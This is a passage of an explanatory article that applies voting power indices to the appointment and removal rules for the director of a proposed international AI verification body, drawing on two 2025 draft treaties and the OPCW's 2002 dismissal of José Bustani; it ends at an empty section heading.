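# Measuring United States and Chinese power over the director of an AI verification body with voting power indices

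## The director's election as a voting problem

An AI verification body would be an international organisation that checks whether states keep to limits they have accepted on artificial intelligence, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It would need a director, and its member states would need a rule for choosing and dismissing that person. Voting power indices measure how much say such a rule gives each voter. To calculate one, a researcher lists the ways the voters could divide and counts how often a given voter could change the result. Napel (2017) lists the UN Security Council, the US Electoral College and the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund among the usual subjects in *Voting Power*, a survey of the field.

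No AI verification body exists, so the calculations use two published draft agreements as stand-ins. In the September 2025 draft, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a council of fifteen states (the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones) would appoint or recall the Director-General by a two-thirds majority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the November 2025 draft, in which the council would at first consist of only the United States and China and would decide by consensus.

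Both drafts aim to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans, and they share a good deal of wording, including the director's title, four-year term and most of the director's powers. This makes them easy to compare, since the voting rule is one of the larger differences between them. Neither is a negotiating text. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the introduction to the September draft, the drafters call many of their quantities guesses.

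### What the director would control

The limits at issue mostly concern computing power. Training a frontier AI system takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few firms can make, so a verifier can start with the hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says a verifier would have to find out where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the AIs trained on them can do. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says companies' self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. Its list of possible checks includes audit trails that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what a developer has done, and protection for whistleblowers.

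How much the director matters depends on who does the inspecting. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Under bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Such an arrangement needs no elected director. Multilateral treaties relied on an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. Hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. For AI, the three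 researchers propose a new organisation modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends out about a hundred international civil servants from The Hague.

A secretariat keeps that advantage only while the states under inspection believe it is neutral, and they will judge its neutrality partly by who runs it. Under both drafts, the director heads the technical staff and can create or disband its divisions, which cover matters such as chip tracking, chip-use verification and research controls. The director also proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguards. When delay would pose a security risk, the director can change the limits on training immediately, and the change stands for thirty days before it needs the council's approval. The director has less direct control over inspections. The council approves challenge inspections, which follow from suspicion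 about a particular site, but it would get much of its information about the site from the director's staff.

Much of that staff work would require judgement. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector has to decide whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present. An article in War on the Rocks describes the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, when seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake and the two sides haggled over the number of on-site inspections. Each side's number was a political judgement about how much doubt its government would tolerate, not a figure supplied by technical experts, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests. A director of an AI body would make smaller judgements of this sort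 every week.

Scher and colleagues expect China to assume that the United States is hiding chips, and vice versa. They also concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information, and their draft would require a developer planning a large training run to show inspectors its code and data. Each government would therefore want to block a director whom it suspected of treating every gap in its records as evasion, or of being careless with its secrets. Each would also have some reason to choose the director, since a friendly one could decide for four years which anomalies deserve attention. A state can easily have the power to block a director without the power to choose one.

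The stakes of the election depend on the rest of the body's design. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to invoke formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. They propose that anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. If the director's staff set those triggers, the post would be even more valuable. Under the November 2025 draft, a hostile director could do less damage, because the United States and China would keep up their own verification, inspectors representing both would have to approve each training run above a certain size, and either government could veto the technical body's decisions. Either power would still have reasons to keep a hostile director out.

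### Where the proposals stand

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI safety, but an international inspectorate with an elected head would go well beyond the incident channel they have agreed to set up. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported for the Associated Press after a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026 that the two sides would establish a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. That month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. A Euronews headline from the same week, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls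 for safety cooperation* (2026), suggests that the two governments are still far apart.

Researchers have made more progress on verification than governments, though they differ about how much. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether an AI agreement is feasible can depend on whether states can verify it, and that they probably could verify many agreements. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and independently audit constraints on frontier development. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, the most recent paper on the two powers, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They find that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and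 that arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

The think tank IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the bilateral dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

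China has founded a different kind of international AI organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States is not a founder. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO is outside the UN system, and analysts describe it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. Its stated purpose, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI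 is beneficial, safe and fair, which is very different from counting chips in other countries' data centres.

WAICO is still relevant because it shows that a sizeable group of states will join an AI organisation without the United States. A verification body, however, would need the United States as a member. Scher and colleagues think no agreement is viable unless both powers belong to it, and they would start with a council of two, partly because a small council can change the rules quickly. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took nearly the opposite view at the Shanghai conference, saying that a handful of countries could not govern the technology. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." How much influence a seat gives a country depends on the voting rule.

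### A game with four voters

Suppose four voters elect the director. The United States has 4 votes, China has 3, a group of European states has 2, and the rest of the world, voting together, has 1. A candidate needs 6 of the 10 votes. These numbers don't come from any draft, and they are small enough to check by hand.

A *voting game* is a list of voters and a rule for which groups of them can pass a decision. The *quota* is the number of votes a decision needs, here 6. A *winning coalition* is any group whose yes votes are enough to meet the quota, whether or not its members are allies or share a motive. The voters can divide into yes and no in sixteen ways, and the candidate is elected in seven of them.

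A *swing* is a case in which one voter's change of vote changes the result. For each winning coalition, a member has a swing if the other members together have fewer than 6 votes.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Members with a swing |
|---|---|---|
| United States, China | 7 | United States, China |
| United States, Europeans | 6 | United States, Europeans |
| United States, China, Europeans | 9 | United States |
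| United States, China, rest | 8 | United States, China |
| United States, Europeans, rest | 7 | United States, Europeans |
| China, Europeans, rest | 6 | China, Europeans, rest |
| All four | 10 | none |

The United States has 5 swings, China 3, the Europeans 3 and the rest of the world 1. China and the Europeans therefore have equal power, although China has 3 votes and the Europeans have 2. Either can elect a director with the United States, since 4 + 3 and 4 + 2 both reach 6. Without the United States, they need both each other and the rest of the world. Swapping one for the other in a coalition that includes only one of them never changes the result. China's third vote matters only when China, the Europeans and the rest of the world vote together, because they need it to reach 6, and it helps the Europeans as much as it helps China.

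Napel opens with a starker case, a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal and none can do it alone, so all three have equal power. Weights are only one way to specify which coalitions win, and many sets of weights can describe the same game. In the four-voter game, votes of 3, 2, 2 and 1 with a quota of 5 produce the same seven winning coalitions, and with those weights China would not appear to outrank the Europeans. Some real rules, such as the qualified majority in the Council of the European Union, do not correspond to any set of weights, so an analyst has to work from the coalitions.

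The same game also shows who can stop an appointment. A *blocking minority* is the smallest number or weight of votes that stops a decision. Here it is 5, because there are 10 votes and the quota is 6. The United States has 4, so the other three voters could elect a director over its objection. It could block an appointment with the rest of the world, and China could block one with the Europeans. If the voters split 5 to 5 along these lines, each side can stop the other's candidate and neither can elect its own.

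A voter has a *veto* when its no is enough to stop a decision whatever the others do. In a game with weights, that happens once the blocking minority is no larger than the voter's own votes. Leave the votes as they are and raise the quota, and the vetoes appear one after another:

| Quota | Blocking minority | Winning coalitions | US swings | China's swings | European swings | Swings of the rest | Voters with a veto |
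|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | none |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | United States |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | United States, China |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | all except the rest |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | all four |

Each party has the same number of votes in every row, but the Europeans' power goes from equalling China's to equalling the rest of the world's, and back again. At a quota of 9, the rest of the world's vote can never change the result, because the other three parties are all needed to reach the quota and together are enough to reach it. At a quota of 10, which amounts to consensus, the rest of the world has as much power with one vote as the United States has with four.

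The table also shows that counting swings is not enough. When the quota rises from 6 to 7, the United States gains a veto, surely the most important change for Washington, yet its swing count stays at 5. The number of winning coalitions falls from seven to five, and the United States now has a swing in all of them. The power to block an appointment and the power to choose the director therefore need separate measures. A veto also has a disadvantage for its holder, because every rise in the quota leaves fewer ways to appoint anyone, including a candidate the holder likes.

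A voting rule can give some members a veto even when every member has one vote. In the Security Council, a decision needs nine votes in favour and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Napel shows that, ignoring abstentions, this rule is equivalent to giving each permanent member 7 votes and each elected member 1, with a quota of 39. Without one permanent member, the other fourteen have only 38 votes, one short of the quota. The September 2025 draft would seat the same five states on a council of the same size but give them no veto, so none of them could block a director's election alone.

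### Origin and purpose of the indices

Several people have invented ways to measure voting power. In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, proposed measuring a voter's power by the chance of being decisive when the others vote at random. In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik used game theory to develop a different measure. They considered every possible order in which voters could join a coalition, and counted how often each voter is the one whose arrival makes it win. Penrose's measure became popular only after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented it in 1965 without knowing of it. The sociologist James Coleman reinvented it again in 1971, but he measured the power to prevent action separately from the power to initiate it, which is the useful distinction for the election of a director.

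Some scholars have dismissed the whole approach because there are so many rival indices, particularly if they already thought that reducing every decision to yes or no was too crude. Napel answers with a comparison from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who likened different solution concepts to different maps of one territory. A road map and a geological map each show some features at the expense of others. This seems right, but it means that anyone who uses an index needs to say which feature they are after.

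All of these measures are *a priori*, meaning that they depend on the voting rule and leave out what the voters want, who their allies are and how well they bargain. Napel acknowledges that they may be of little help in predicting a particular vote. They are useful for comparing rules, because they show what role a rule assigns to each voter and who gains or loses if it changes. Negotiators of an AI treaty could use them this way, since they would have to settle the rule years before they knew the candidates. A European delegation, for example, would see from the table above why it should resist a quota of 7.

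The American and Chinese delegations would know more than the method assumes. They could not name the candidates of the 2030s, but they would know that their countries were rivals and have a fair idea of which states tend to side with each. The count of swings leaves this out, giving a coalition of the United States and China the same weight as a coalition of the United States and the Europeans.

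## Writing down the appointment and removal procedure

The four-voter election came with its votes and quota already fixed. Treaties rarely spell out so much. "Two-thirds majority" can mean several different rules, and an analyst who picks the wrong one will compute exact figures for a body that nobody has proposed. Before counting any swings, the analyst needs answers to six questions:

1. Who votes, and can a member lose its vote, for instance by not paying its dues?
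2. What share of the votes does a decision need, and is it a share of all members, of the members in the room, or of those who vote yes or no?
3. Does an abstention work like a no, or does it drop out of the total?
4. What is the quorum, the number of members who must be present for a vote to be valid?
5. Does one organ decide alone, or does one nominate and another approve?
6. What happens if the vote fails?

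The analyst has to write down the rules for appointing a director separately from the rules for removing one, because the two can differ even where the same states vote on both.

### The September 2025 draft

Under Article III of the September 2025 draft, each member of the fifteen-seat council has one vote. Appointing or recalling the Director-General requires a two-thirds majority, and the quorum is two-thirds of the council. On the plainest reading, ten states must vote yes, so any six can block the decision by voting no, abstaining or not attending.

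The drafters do not specify which total they mean, however. If they mean two-thirds of the votes cast, the number of yes votes a candidate needs depends on how many states vote:

| States voting yes or no | Yes votes needed | No votes that block |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 6 |
| 14 | 10 | 5 |
| 13 | 9 | 5 |
| 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 11 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 |

Ten members make a quorum. If only ten attend and all vote, seven states can appoint or recall a director, which is fewer than half the council. Abstentions could lower that number further, because an abstaining state counts towards the quorum but casts no vote. With ten present and four abstaining, a vote of four to two would be enough.

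Both readings have some support. The same article uses the phrase "present and voting" for the council's decisions on technical changes, so a lawyer could argue that the drafters deliberately left it out of the rule on the director. The quorum of ten is weak evidence for the other reading. If the rule means two-thirds of all members, the ten yes votes it requires already guarantee that ten members are in the room, and the quorum adds nothing to these votes. But the quorum also governs the council's ordinary decisions, where it would still have a use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose wording the draft follows closely in places, avoids this ambiguity. Under its *Article VIII*, the conference of all members decides matters of substance by two-thirds of "members present and voting", and the 41-member Executive Council by two-thirds "of all its members". Adding either phrase to the AI draft's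 rule on the director would settle which reading is correct.

If only votes cast count, the quorum can also give opponents of a motion a reason to leave rather than vote against it. Suppose ten states attend, seven support recalling the director and three oppose it. If all ten vote, the recall passes. If one of the three opponents walks out instead, only nine members remain, too few for a quorum, and the vote is invalid. A model in which states can only vote yes or no cannot represent this tactic.

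If a recall fails, the director stays. The draft has no such obvious default for a failed appointment, and it names no deputy. The four-year term is renewable once, presumably by the same two-thirds vote as the original appointment. On the all-members reading, a director with six firm supporters is safe from recall but needs ten for a second term. Those supporters may not stay on the council, though. Its ten elected members serve two-year terms, and half of their seats come up each year, so all ten seats will have been up for election within two years of the director's appointment. Each party to the treaty has one vote in those elections, and a government that wanted to replace the director could start by trying to get different members elected to the council.

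### The November 2025 draft

Scher and colleagues' draft has a much shorter rule. All "proactive" decisions of the council require consensus, and without it the proposed changes are not adopted. While the council consists only of the United States and China, the only winning coalition is the two together. The council may admit more members, and each new member would also have a veto. The draft does not define "proactive" or "consensus". A recall would change who holds the office, so it is presumably proactive. Diplomats often take consensus to mean that nobody objects, in which case a country could let a candidate through without endorsing them.

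The United States and China can each block a successor, and each can protect an incumbent. These abilities conflict when a term ends, and the draft does not say what happens if it expires before the council has agreed on anyone. The outcome depends on the missing rule if, for example, the United States is content with the director and China wants someone else. If the incumbent stays until the council agrees on a successor, the United States can keep the director by rejecting every other candidate, perhaps even beyond the draft's two-term limit. If the post falls vacant instead, China can end the director's tenure by refusing to renew it, although it cannot install its own candidate. If a deputy takes over, the main dispute will be over who becomes deputy.

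A government that liked the existing limits could tolerate a long vacancy in the director's office more easily than one that thought them out of date. Without a director, changes to the technical rules would stop or rest on doubtful authority, as would exemptions for medical or self-driving systems, which the director has to judge safe. American and Chinese inspectors could still approve or refuse individual training runs, because they represent their governments.

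The voting game is the same in all three cases, with two voters who each have a veto and the same number of swings. A power index therefore gives the United States and China equal power whatever the default, even though the default may determine which of them gets the outcome it wants. Anyone who publishes index values for a consensus rule should state the default next to them.

### Blocking an appointment and blocking a removal

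The power to block reduces a director's independence in the appointment vote but can protect it in the removal vote. A candidate who needs Washington's consent to take office has a reason to offer something in return, such as a senior post for an American or tolerance of gaps in American records. Once in office, a director who reports an undeclared American data centre keeps the job as long as Beijing blocks a recall, and one who reports a Chinese data centre can rely on Washington to do the same.

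A director whom only one government protects from removal may become that government's client. Under the all-members reading of the September draft, any six of fifteen states can prevent a recall, so a director could draw protection from different states at different times and owe less to each. This protection weakens as the first term runs out. Renewal is effectively a new appointment, so by about the third year a director who hopes for a second term is again exposed to pressure from the states that control appointments. A single, longer term would remove that pressure, but a bad director would also stay in office longer.

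The votes to appoint and remove a director therefore need not have the same threshold. Drafters who want an independent director could make removal harder than appointment. In 2002 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did roughly the opposite, largely because their treaty had a rule for appointing a director but none for removing one.

### The removal of José Bustani

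José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). He took office in 1997, and in May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the member states gave him a second four-year term by acclamation. The convention forbids a third term, so he could not seek another renewal. A government that wanted him gone before 2005 had to make him resign or have him dismissed.

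Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) quotes the State Department, which wanted Bustani removed and complained of financial mismanagement, demoralised staff and "ill-considered initiatives". Bustani's defenders thought Washington resented his insistence on equal access for inspectors in every country and his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention. Trevor Findlay, an independent observer who ran a verification research centre in London, called the American campaign ham-fisted but also thought the organisation was poorly managed.

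The United States tried the Executive Council first. On 22 March 2002, 17 members supported a motion of no confidence, 5 opposed it, 18 abstained and one was absent. The motion failed because the Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all 41 members, which meant 28 votes. Disarmament Diplomacy describes it as carried, which would be right if only votes for and against counted, since 77% of those were in favour. The Council had no formal power to dismiss the director even if the motion had passed.

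The United States then asked for a special session of the full conference, which under the convention needs the support of a third of the members, or 49 of the 145 states. Bustani maintained that the convention did not allow his dismissal at all. His assistant, Gordon Vachon, said dismissal would require two-thirds of the whole membership, while other reports put the threshold at two-thirds of those present and voting.

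The conference treated the motion as an ordinary matter of substance. For these, the OPCW's rules of procedure require two-thirds of the members present and voting, and define that phrase as members who cast a valid yes or no. According to OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002), 113 states took part. On 22 April, 48 voted to dismiss Bustani, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. Disarmament Diplomacy has only six votes against because it leaves out Belarus, but Brugger (2002), reporting for the Arms Control Association, also counts seven. The same 48 votes give very different results against different totals:

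| Two-thirds of what? | Total | Yes votes needed | Result with 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for or against | 55 | 37 | passes with 11 to spare |
| States voting yes, no or "abstention" | 98 | 66 | fails by 18 |
| States taking part in the session | 113 | 76 | fails by 28 |
| All members | 145 | 97 | fails by 49 |

The motion won 87% of the votes cast and the support of 33% of the membership. It would have failed if the rule had required even a simple majority of the states that answered the roll-call, since only 48 of those 98 states voted for it.

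Bustani would have kept his post if 18 of the 43 abstainers had voted against removing him. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or at least two yes votes for every no. With 17 more votes against, the count would have been 48 to 24, which is exactly two-thirds, and the motion would still have passed. The abstainers included France, South Africa, Indonesia and seven South American states, among them Argentina and Chile. The United States had far more support than it needed. Against seven opponents, 14 yes votes would have been enough, so 34 of the 48 states that voted yes could have abstained without changing the result.

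The 43 abstainers could also have stopped the vote without voting against the United States, by leaving the hall. The conference's quorum is a majority of all members, in this case 73, and at most 70 of the participating states would have remained.

The table accurately shows how the result changes under each rule if the votes stay fixed, but it cannot establish that Bustani would have survived under another rule, because governments might have voted differently. According to the Sun Journal, the American delegation had suggested that it would withhold its dues, 22% of the budget, if Bustani stayed. Many states had reason not to offend Washington but little wish to dismiss a director who had done nothing clearly wrong, and abstaining let them avoid doing either. If the rule had counted all members, an abstention would have had the same effect as a no vote, and the Americans would have pressed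 the abstainers much harder.

Even the list of voters was uncertain until just before the vote. A member whose arrears reach two years' contributions loses its vote unless the conference makes an exception. The official lists of states voting for, voting against, abstaining or absent omit thirteen of the participating states. The Sun Journal puts the number without voting rights at 15, which equals the thirteen plus the two absentees. Some governments reportedly paid their arrears in the days or hours before the vote. Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had offered to pay some of these governments' arrears, which an American official denied.

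The director was easier to remove than to appoint because the conference acted without the Council. Appointing a director of the OPCW requires a recommendation from the Council, where 28 of 41 members must agree, and then the approval of the conference. If removal had required the same steps, it would have failed in March, when only 17 Council members voted for it.

After the dismissal, the deputy, John Gee of Australia, ran the secretariat. The conference wanted a successor by 10 June, but the Council did not agree on a name until 16 July. The conference appointed Rogelio Pfirter by acclamation on 25 July, 94 days after it voted Bustani out. Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes between international organisations and their staff. The tribunal ruled in his favour, and *Casenote*, a legal commentary, says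 its judgment "purports to set aside" the conference's decision. If the treaty had specified who could remove the director, on what grounds and by what majority, the tribunal would have had much less to decide.

A similar pattern to 2002 appeared in April 2021, when the OPCW, which by then had 193 members, voted on measures against Syria for using chemical weapons. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* gives the result as 87 for, 15 against and 34 abstaining. The 87 votes were 85% of those cast, but four short of two-thirds of the 136 states that answered the roll-call. This time 29 of the 34 abstainers would have had to vote no to defeat the proposal.

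### Two-stage procedures and other existing rules

The OPCW's procedure, in which a small organ recommends a director and a large one confirms the choice, is common among inspectorates. At the IAEA, the 35-seat Board of Governors chooses the Director General and the General Conference of all members approves the choice. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note, gives the Board's threshold as two-thirds. That is 24 votes if all 35 members vote, or 23 if one abstains and the threshold is a share of votes cast. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the CTBTO would use the same two stages as the OPCW, with a council of 51. The treaty has not entered into force, so a preparatory commission under an executive secretary currently runs the monitoring network.

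A two-stage procedure can be modelled as two voting games, both of which a coalition must win. Suppose five states choose a director by simple majority. Each state has a swing, meaning that its vote decides the outcome, in 6 of the 16 ways the other four can divide. Now suppose that three of the five form a council, that at least two council members must also approve the choice, and that each state votes the same way at both stages. A council member now has 7 swings and a state outside the council has only 3, because an outsider's vote matters only when exactly two council members are in favour and the other outsider is against. A seat on the nominating organ, here the council, can therefore give a state much more voting power than a seat in the plenary alone, even where each member has one vote in each body.

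The two organs may also treat abstentions differently. In the OPCW's Council, 14 members can withhold a recommendation by not voting yes. FDD (2021), a study of OPCW voting by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, counts 38 member states as frequent abstainers and argues that they make the Council's two-thirds majority harder to reach. It makes a similar argument about the conference, but there the effect of an abstention depends on how the state would otherwise have voted. An abstention by a state that would have voted yes deprives the proposal of a vote, while an abstention by a likely opponent helps it, since supporters no longer need two yes votes to outweigh that state's no.

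ITER, the international fusion project, has a stricter rule. According to Forethought, it elects its Director-General by unanimity, although it weights members' votes on other matters. Both the United States and China are members, so ITER is the closest working parallel to the November draft's consensus rule. The parallel is limited, because a government with something to hide could benefit from deadlock in an AI inspectorate, whereas at ITER the result is a delayed reactor.

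China's new AI organisation, WAICO, has a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes the Council's general voting rule in Article 7 of the founding agreement. Two-thirds of all members make a quorum, and members must first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. He expects Article 7 to cause some problems early on. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports that WAICO has 37 members and was still settling its leadership and governance. If the Council chose the head of the Secretariat under the general rule, 25 members would make a quorum and, with all 25 voting, 17 could make the appointment. Any 13 members could prevent the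 appointment by staying away, because the remaining 24 would be too few for a quorum.

### Voting games with three options

The voting games so far have allowed only yes and no votes. Napel makes the same simplification when he assigns weights to the Security Council, but acknowledges that abstention matters there in practice. A permanent member that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can abstain, and the others can still pass it. In a yes-or-no model, that member must either support the proposal or veto it.

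The political theorists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover extended voting games in the 1990s to include abstention as a third option. The analyst lists every way of dividing the voters into yes, no and abstain, and records whether the decision passes in each, instead of listing the coalitions that can pass it. A passing decision must still pass if a voter moves from no to abstaining, or from abstaining to yes. To measure a voter's power, the analyst takes every combination of the other voters' choices and counts those in which the voter has a swing, meaning that it could change the result by moving from no to yes. If each option is equally likely, the share of combinations with a swing corresponds to the absolute Banzhaf index, which is the voter's probability of having a swing.

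Three states with one vote each are enough to show the effect. Under one rule, a decision needs yes votes from two-thirds of all members, so two of the three. Under the other, it needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and at least one yes. The two other states can vote in nine ways:

| The two other states | Number of ways | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 1 | passes regardless | passes regardless |
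| One yes, one no | 2 | passes if the third votes yes | passes if the third votes yes |
| One yes, one abstains | 2 | passes if the third votes yes | passes unless the third votes no |
| Both abstain | 1 | fails regardless | passes if the third votes yes |
| One no, one abstains | 2 | fails regardless | fails regardless |
| Both no | 1 | fails regardless | fails regardless |

The third state can change the result in 4 of 9 cases if all members count, and in 5 of 9 if only votes cast count. A yes-or-no model gives one-half for both rules, so it doesn't show the difference. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no when all members count, but when only votes cast count, the choice between the two decides the result in two cases. The 43 members that abstained in 2002 could, as a group, have changed the result by voting no.

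States often use the third option. The Trench compares the 2021 vote on Syria with a 2018 vote to set up a team to identify the users of chemical weapons there. Of the 193 members, 64 changed category between the votes, but only Botswana and the Philippines moved directly between no and yes. The other 62 moved into or out of abstention, absence or not registering.

Assuming that yes, no and abstention are equally likely is as artificial as assuming that yes and no are equally likely in the yes-or-no game. Of the states that answered the roll-call, 44% abstained in the Bustani vote and 25% in the 2021 vote on Syria, and an analyst could reasonably use either figure instead of one-third. Allowing abstention also raises the number of ways fifteen states can vote from 32,768 to more than 14 million, which a computer can still handle easily.

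The simple yes-or-no model, with a quota of ten, is still a sensible place to start for the fifteen-seat council, because both readings of the September draft require ten votes when all fifteen states attend and vote yes or no. The readings require different numbers of votes once two states abstain or stay away. Judging by the OPCW's record, this is likely when the candidate is controversial.

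## Choosing a measure of blocking and of capture

In the September draft, a fifteen-seat council needs ten votes to elect a director. If the five permanent members of the Security Council each gained a veto and the ten-vote threshold stayed the same, the power of the United States would nearly triple by one standard index and fall by about two-thirds by another. Both figures are correct because the indices measure different things, and some indices are poor guides to whether a government can block a candidate or install one.

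### The formulas

All the measures start from the winning coalitions. The formulas use these symbols:

- *n* is the number of voters, who can divide into yes and no in 2ⁿ ways.
- *W* is the number of winning coalitions.
- *S* is one voter's number of swings, meaning the winning coalitions that would fail if that voter left.
- *T* is the total of all voters' swings.
- *k* is the number of members in a particular coalition.
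- An exclamation mark means "multiply all the whole numbers up to this one", so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. By convention 0! is 1.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Power to act, *A* | *W* / 2ⁿ |
| Absolute Banzhaf index, *B* | *S* / 2ⁿ⁻¹ |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | *S* / *T* |
| Blocking power, *P* | *S* / *W* |
| Initiative power, *I* | *S* / (2ⁿ − *W*) |
| Shapley–Shubik index | (*k* − 1)! × (*n* − *k*)! / *n*!, added up over every winning coalition in which the voter has a swing |

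In the absolute Banzhaf index, 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of ways the other voters can divide. In initiative power, 2ⁿ − *W* is the number of losing coalitions. The Shapley–Shubik formula counts the orderings, out of *n*! in all, in which a voter completes a coalition. If the coalition has *k* members, the other *k* − 1 can arrive before the voter in any order and the remaining *n* − *k* after it in any order.

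The original Council of the European Economic Community makes a good test because *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) gives its swing counts. From 1958 to 1972, Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes, and 14 of the 64 possible coalitions had enough votes to win. The paper counts a country's swings by subtracting the number of winning coalitions without it from the number with it. This works because any coalition that wins without a country also wins with it, so the two cancel out. Germany belongs to 12 winning coalitions and is missing from 2, which gives it 10 swings.

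| | Votes | Swings | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Blocking power | Initiative power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 4 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.238 | 0.233 | 0.714 | 0.200 |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 2 | 6 | 0.188 | 0.143 | 0.150 | 0.429 | 0.120 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Luxembourg's scores are zero because every other country had an even number of votes and the quota was even, so Luxembourg's single vote could never complete a majority.

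Belgium's Shapley–Shubik index shows how that formula works. Belgium has a swing when it joins the Netherlands and exactly two of the three large countries, with or without Luxembourg. The three coalitions without Luxembourg have four members, and each contributes 3! × 2! / 6!, or 1/60. The three with Luxembourg have five members, and each contributes 4! × 1! / 6!, or 1/30. The six contributions add up to 0.15. The normalised Banzhaf index weights all six swings equally, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index gives the five-member coalitions twice the weight of the four-member ones.

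Coleman's two measures follow from the absolute Banzhaf index and the power to act. A winning coalition that fails when a voter leaves is also a losing coalition that wins when the voter joins, so the same *S* serves for both. Turning the first two formulas round gives *S* = *B* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ and *W* = *A* × 2ⁿ. Substituting these into the formulas for blocking and initiative power, the powers of two cancel except for a single factor of 2:

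- *P* = *B* / 2*A*
- *I* = *B* / 2(1 − *A*)

For Germany, *B* is 10/32 and *A* is 14/64, so *P* is 10/14 and *I* is 10/50, as in the table. Lane, in *International Organisation Analyed with the Power Index Method*, rearranges the first relation to express the Banzhaf index as twice the power to act times blocking power. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, point out that *B* is the harmonic mean of *P* and *I*. The harmonic mean of two numbers is never more than twice the smaller one, so a voter who can block everything but initiate almost nothing has a low Banzhaf index.

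Under any one rule, the ratio of *P* to *I* is (1 − *A*) / *A* for every voter. A country with more blocking power than another therefore always has more initiative power too, and Życzkowski and Słomczyński call the two powers sides of the same coin. Normalising either one gives the normalised Banzhaf index. According to Felsenthal and Machover, scholars in the 1970s concluded from this that Coleman had mostly repeated Banzhaf's work. That conclusion is fair for comparing countries under one rule but not for comparing two rules, because the power to act changes and *P* and *I* can then move in opposite directions.

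### Adding five vetoes to the council

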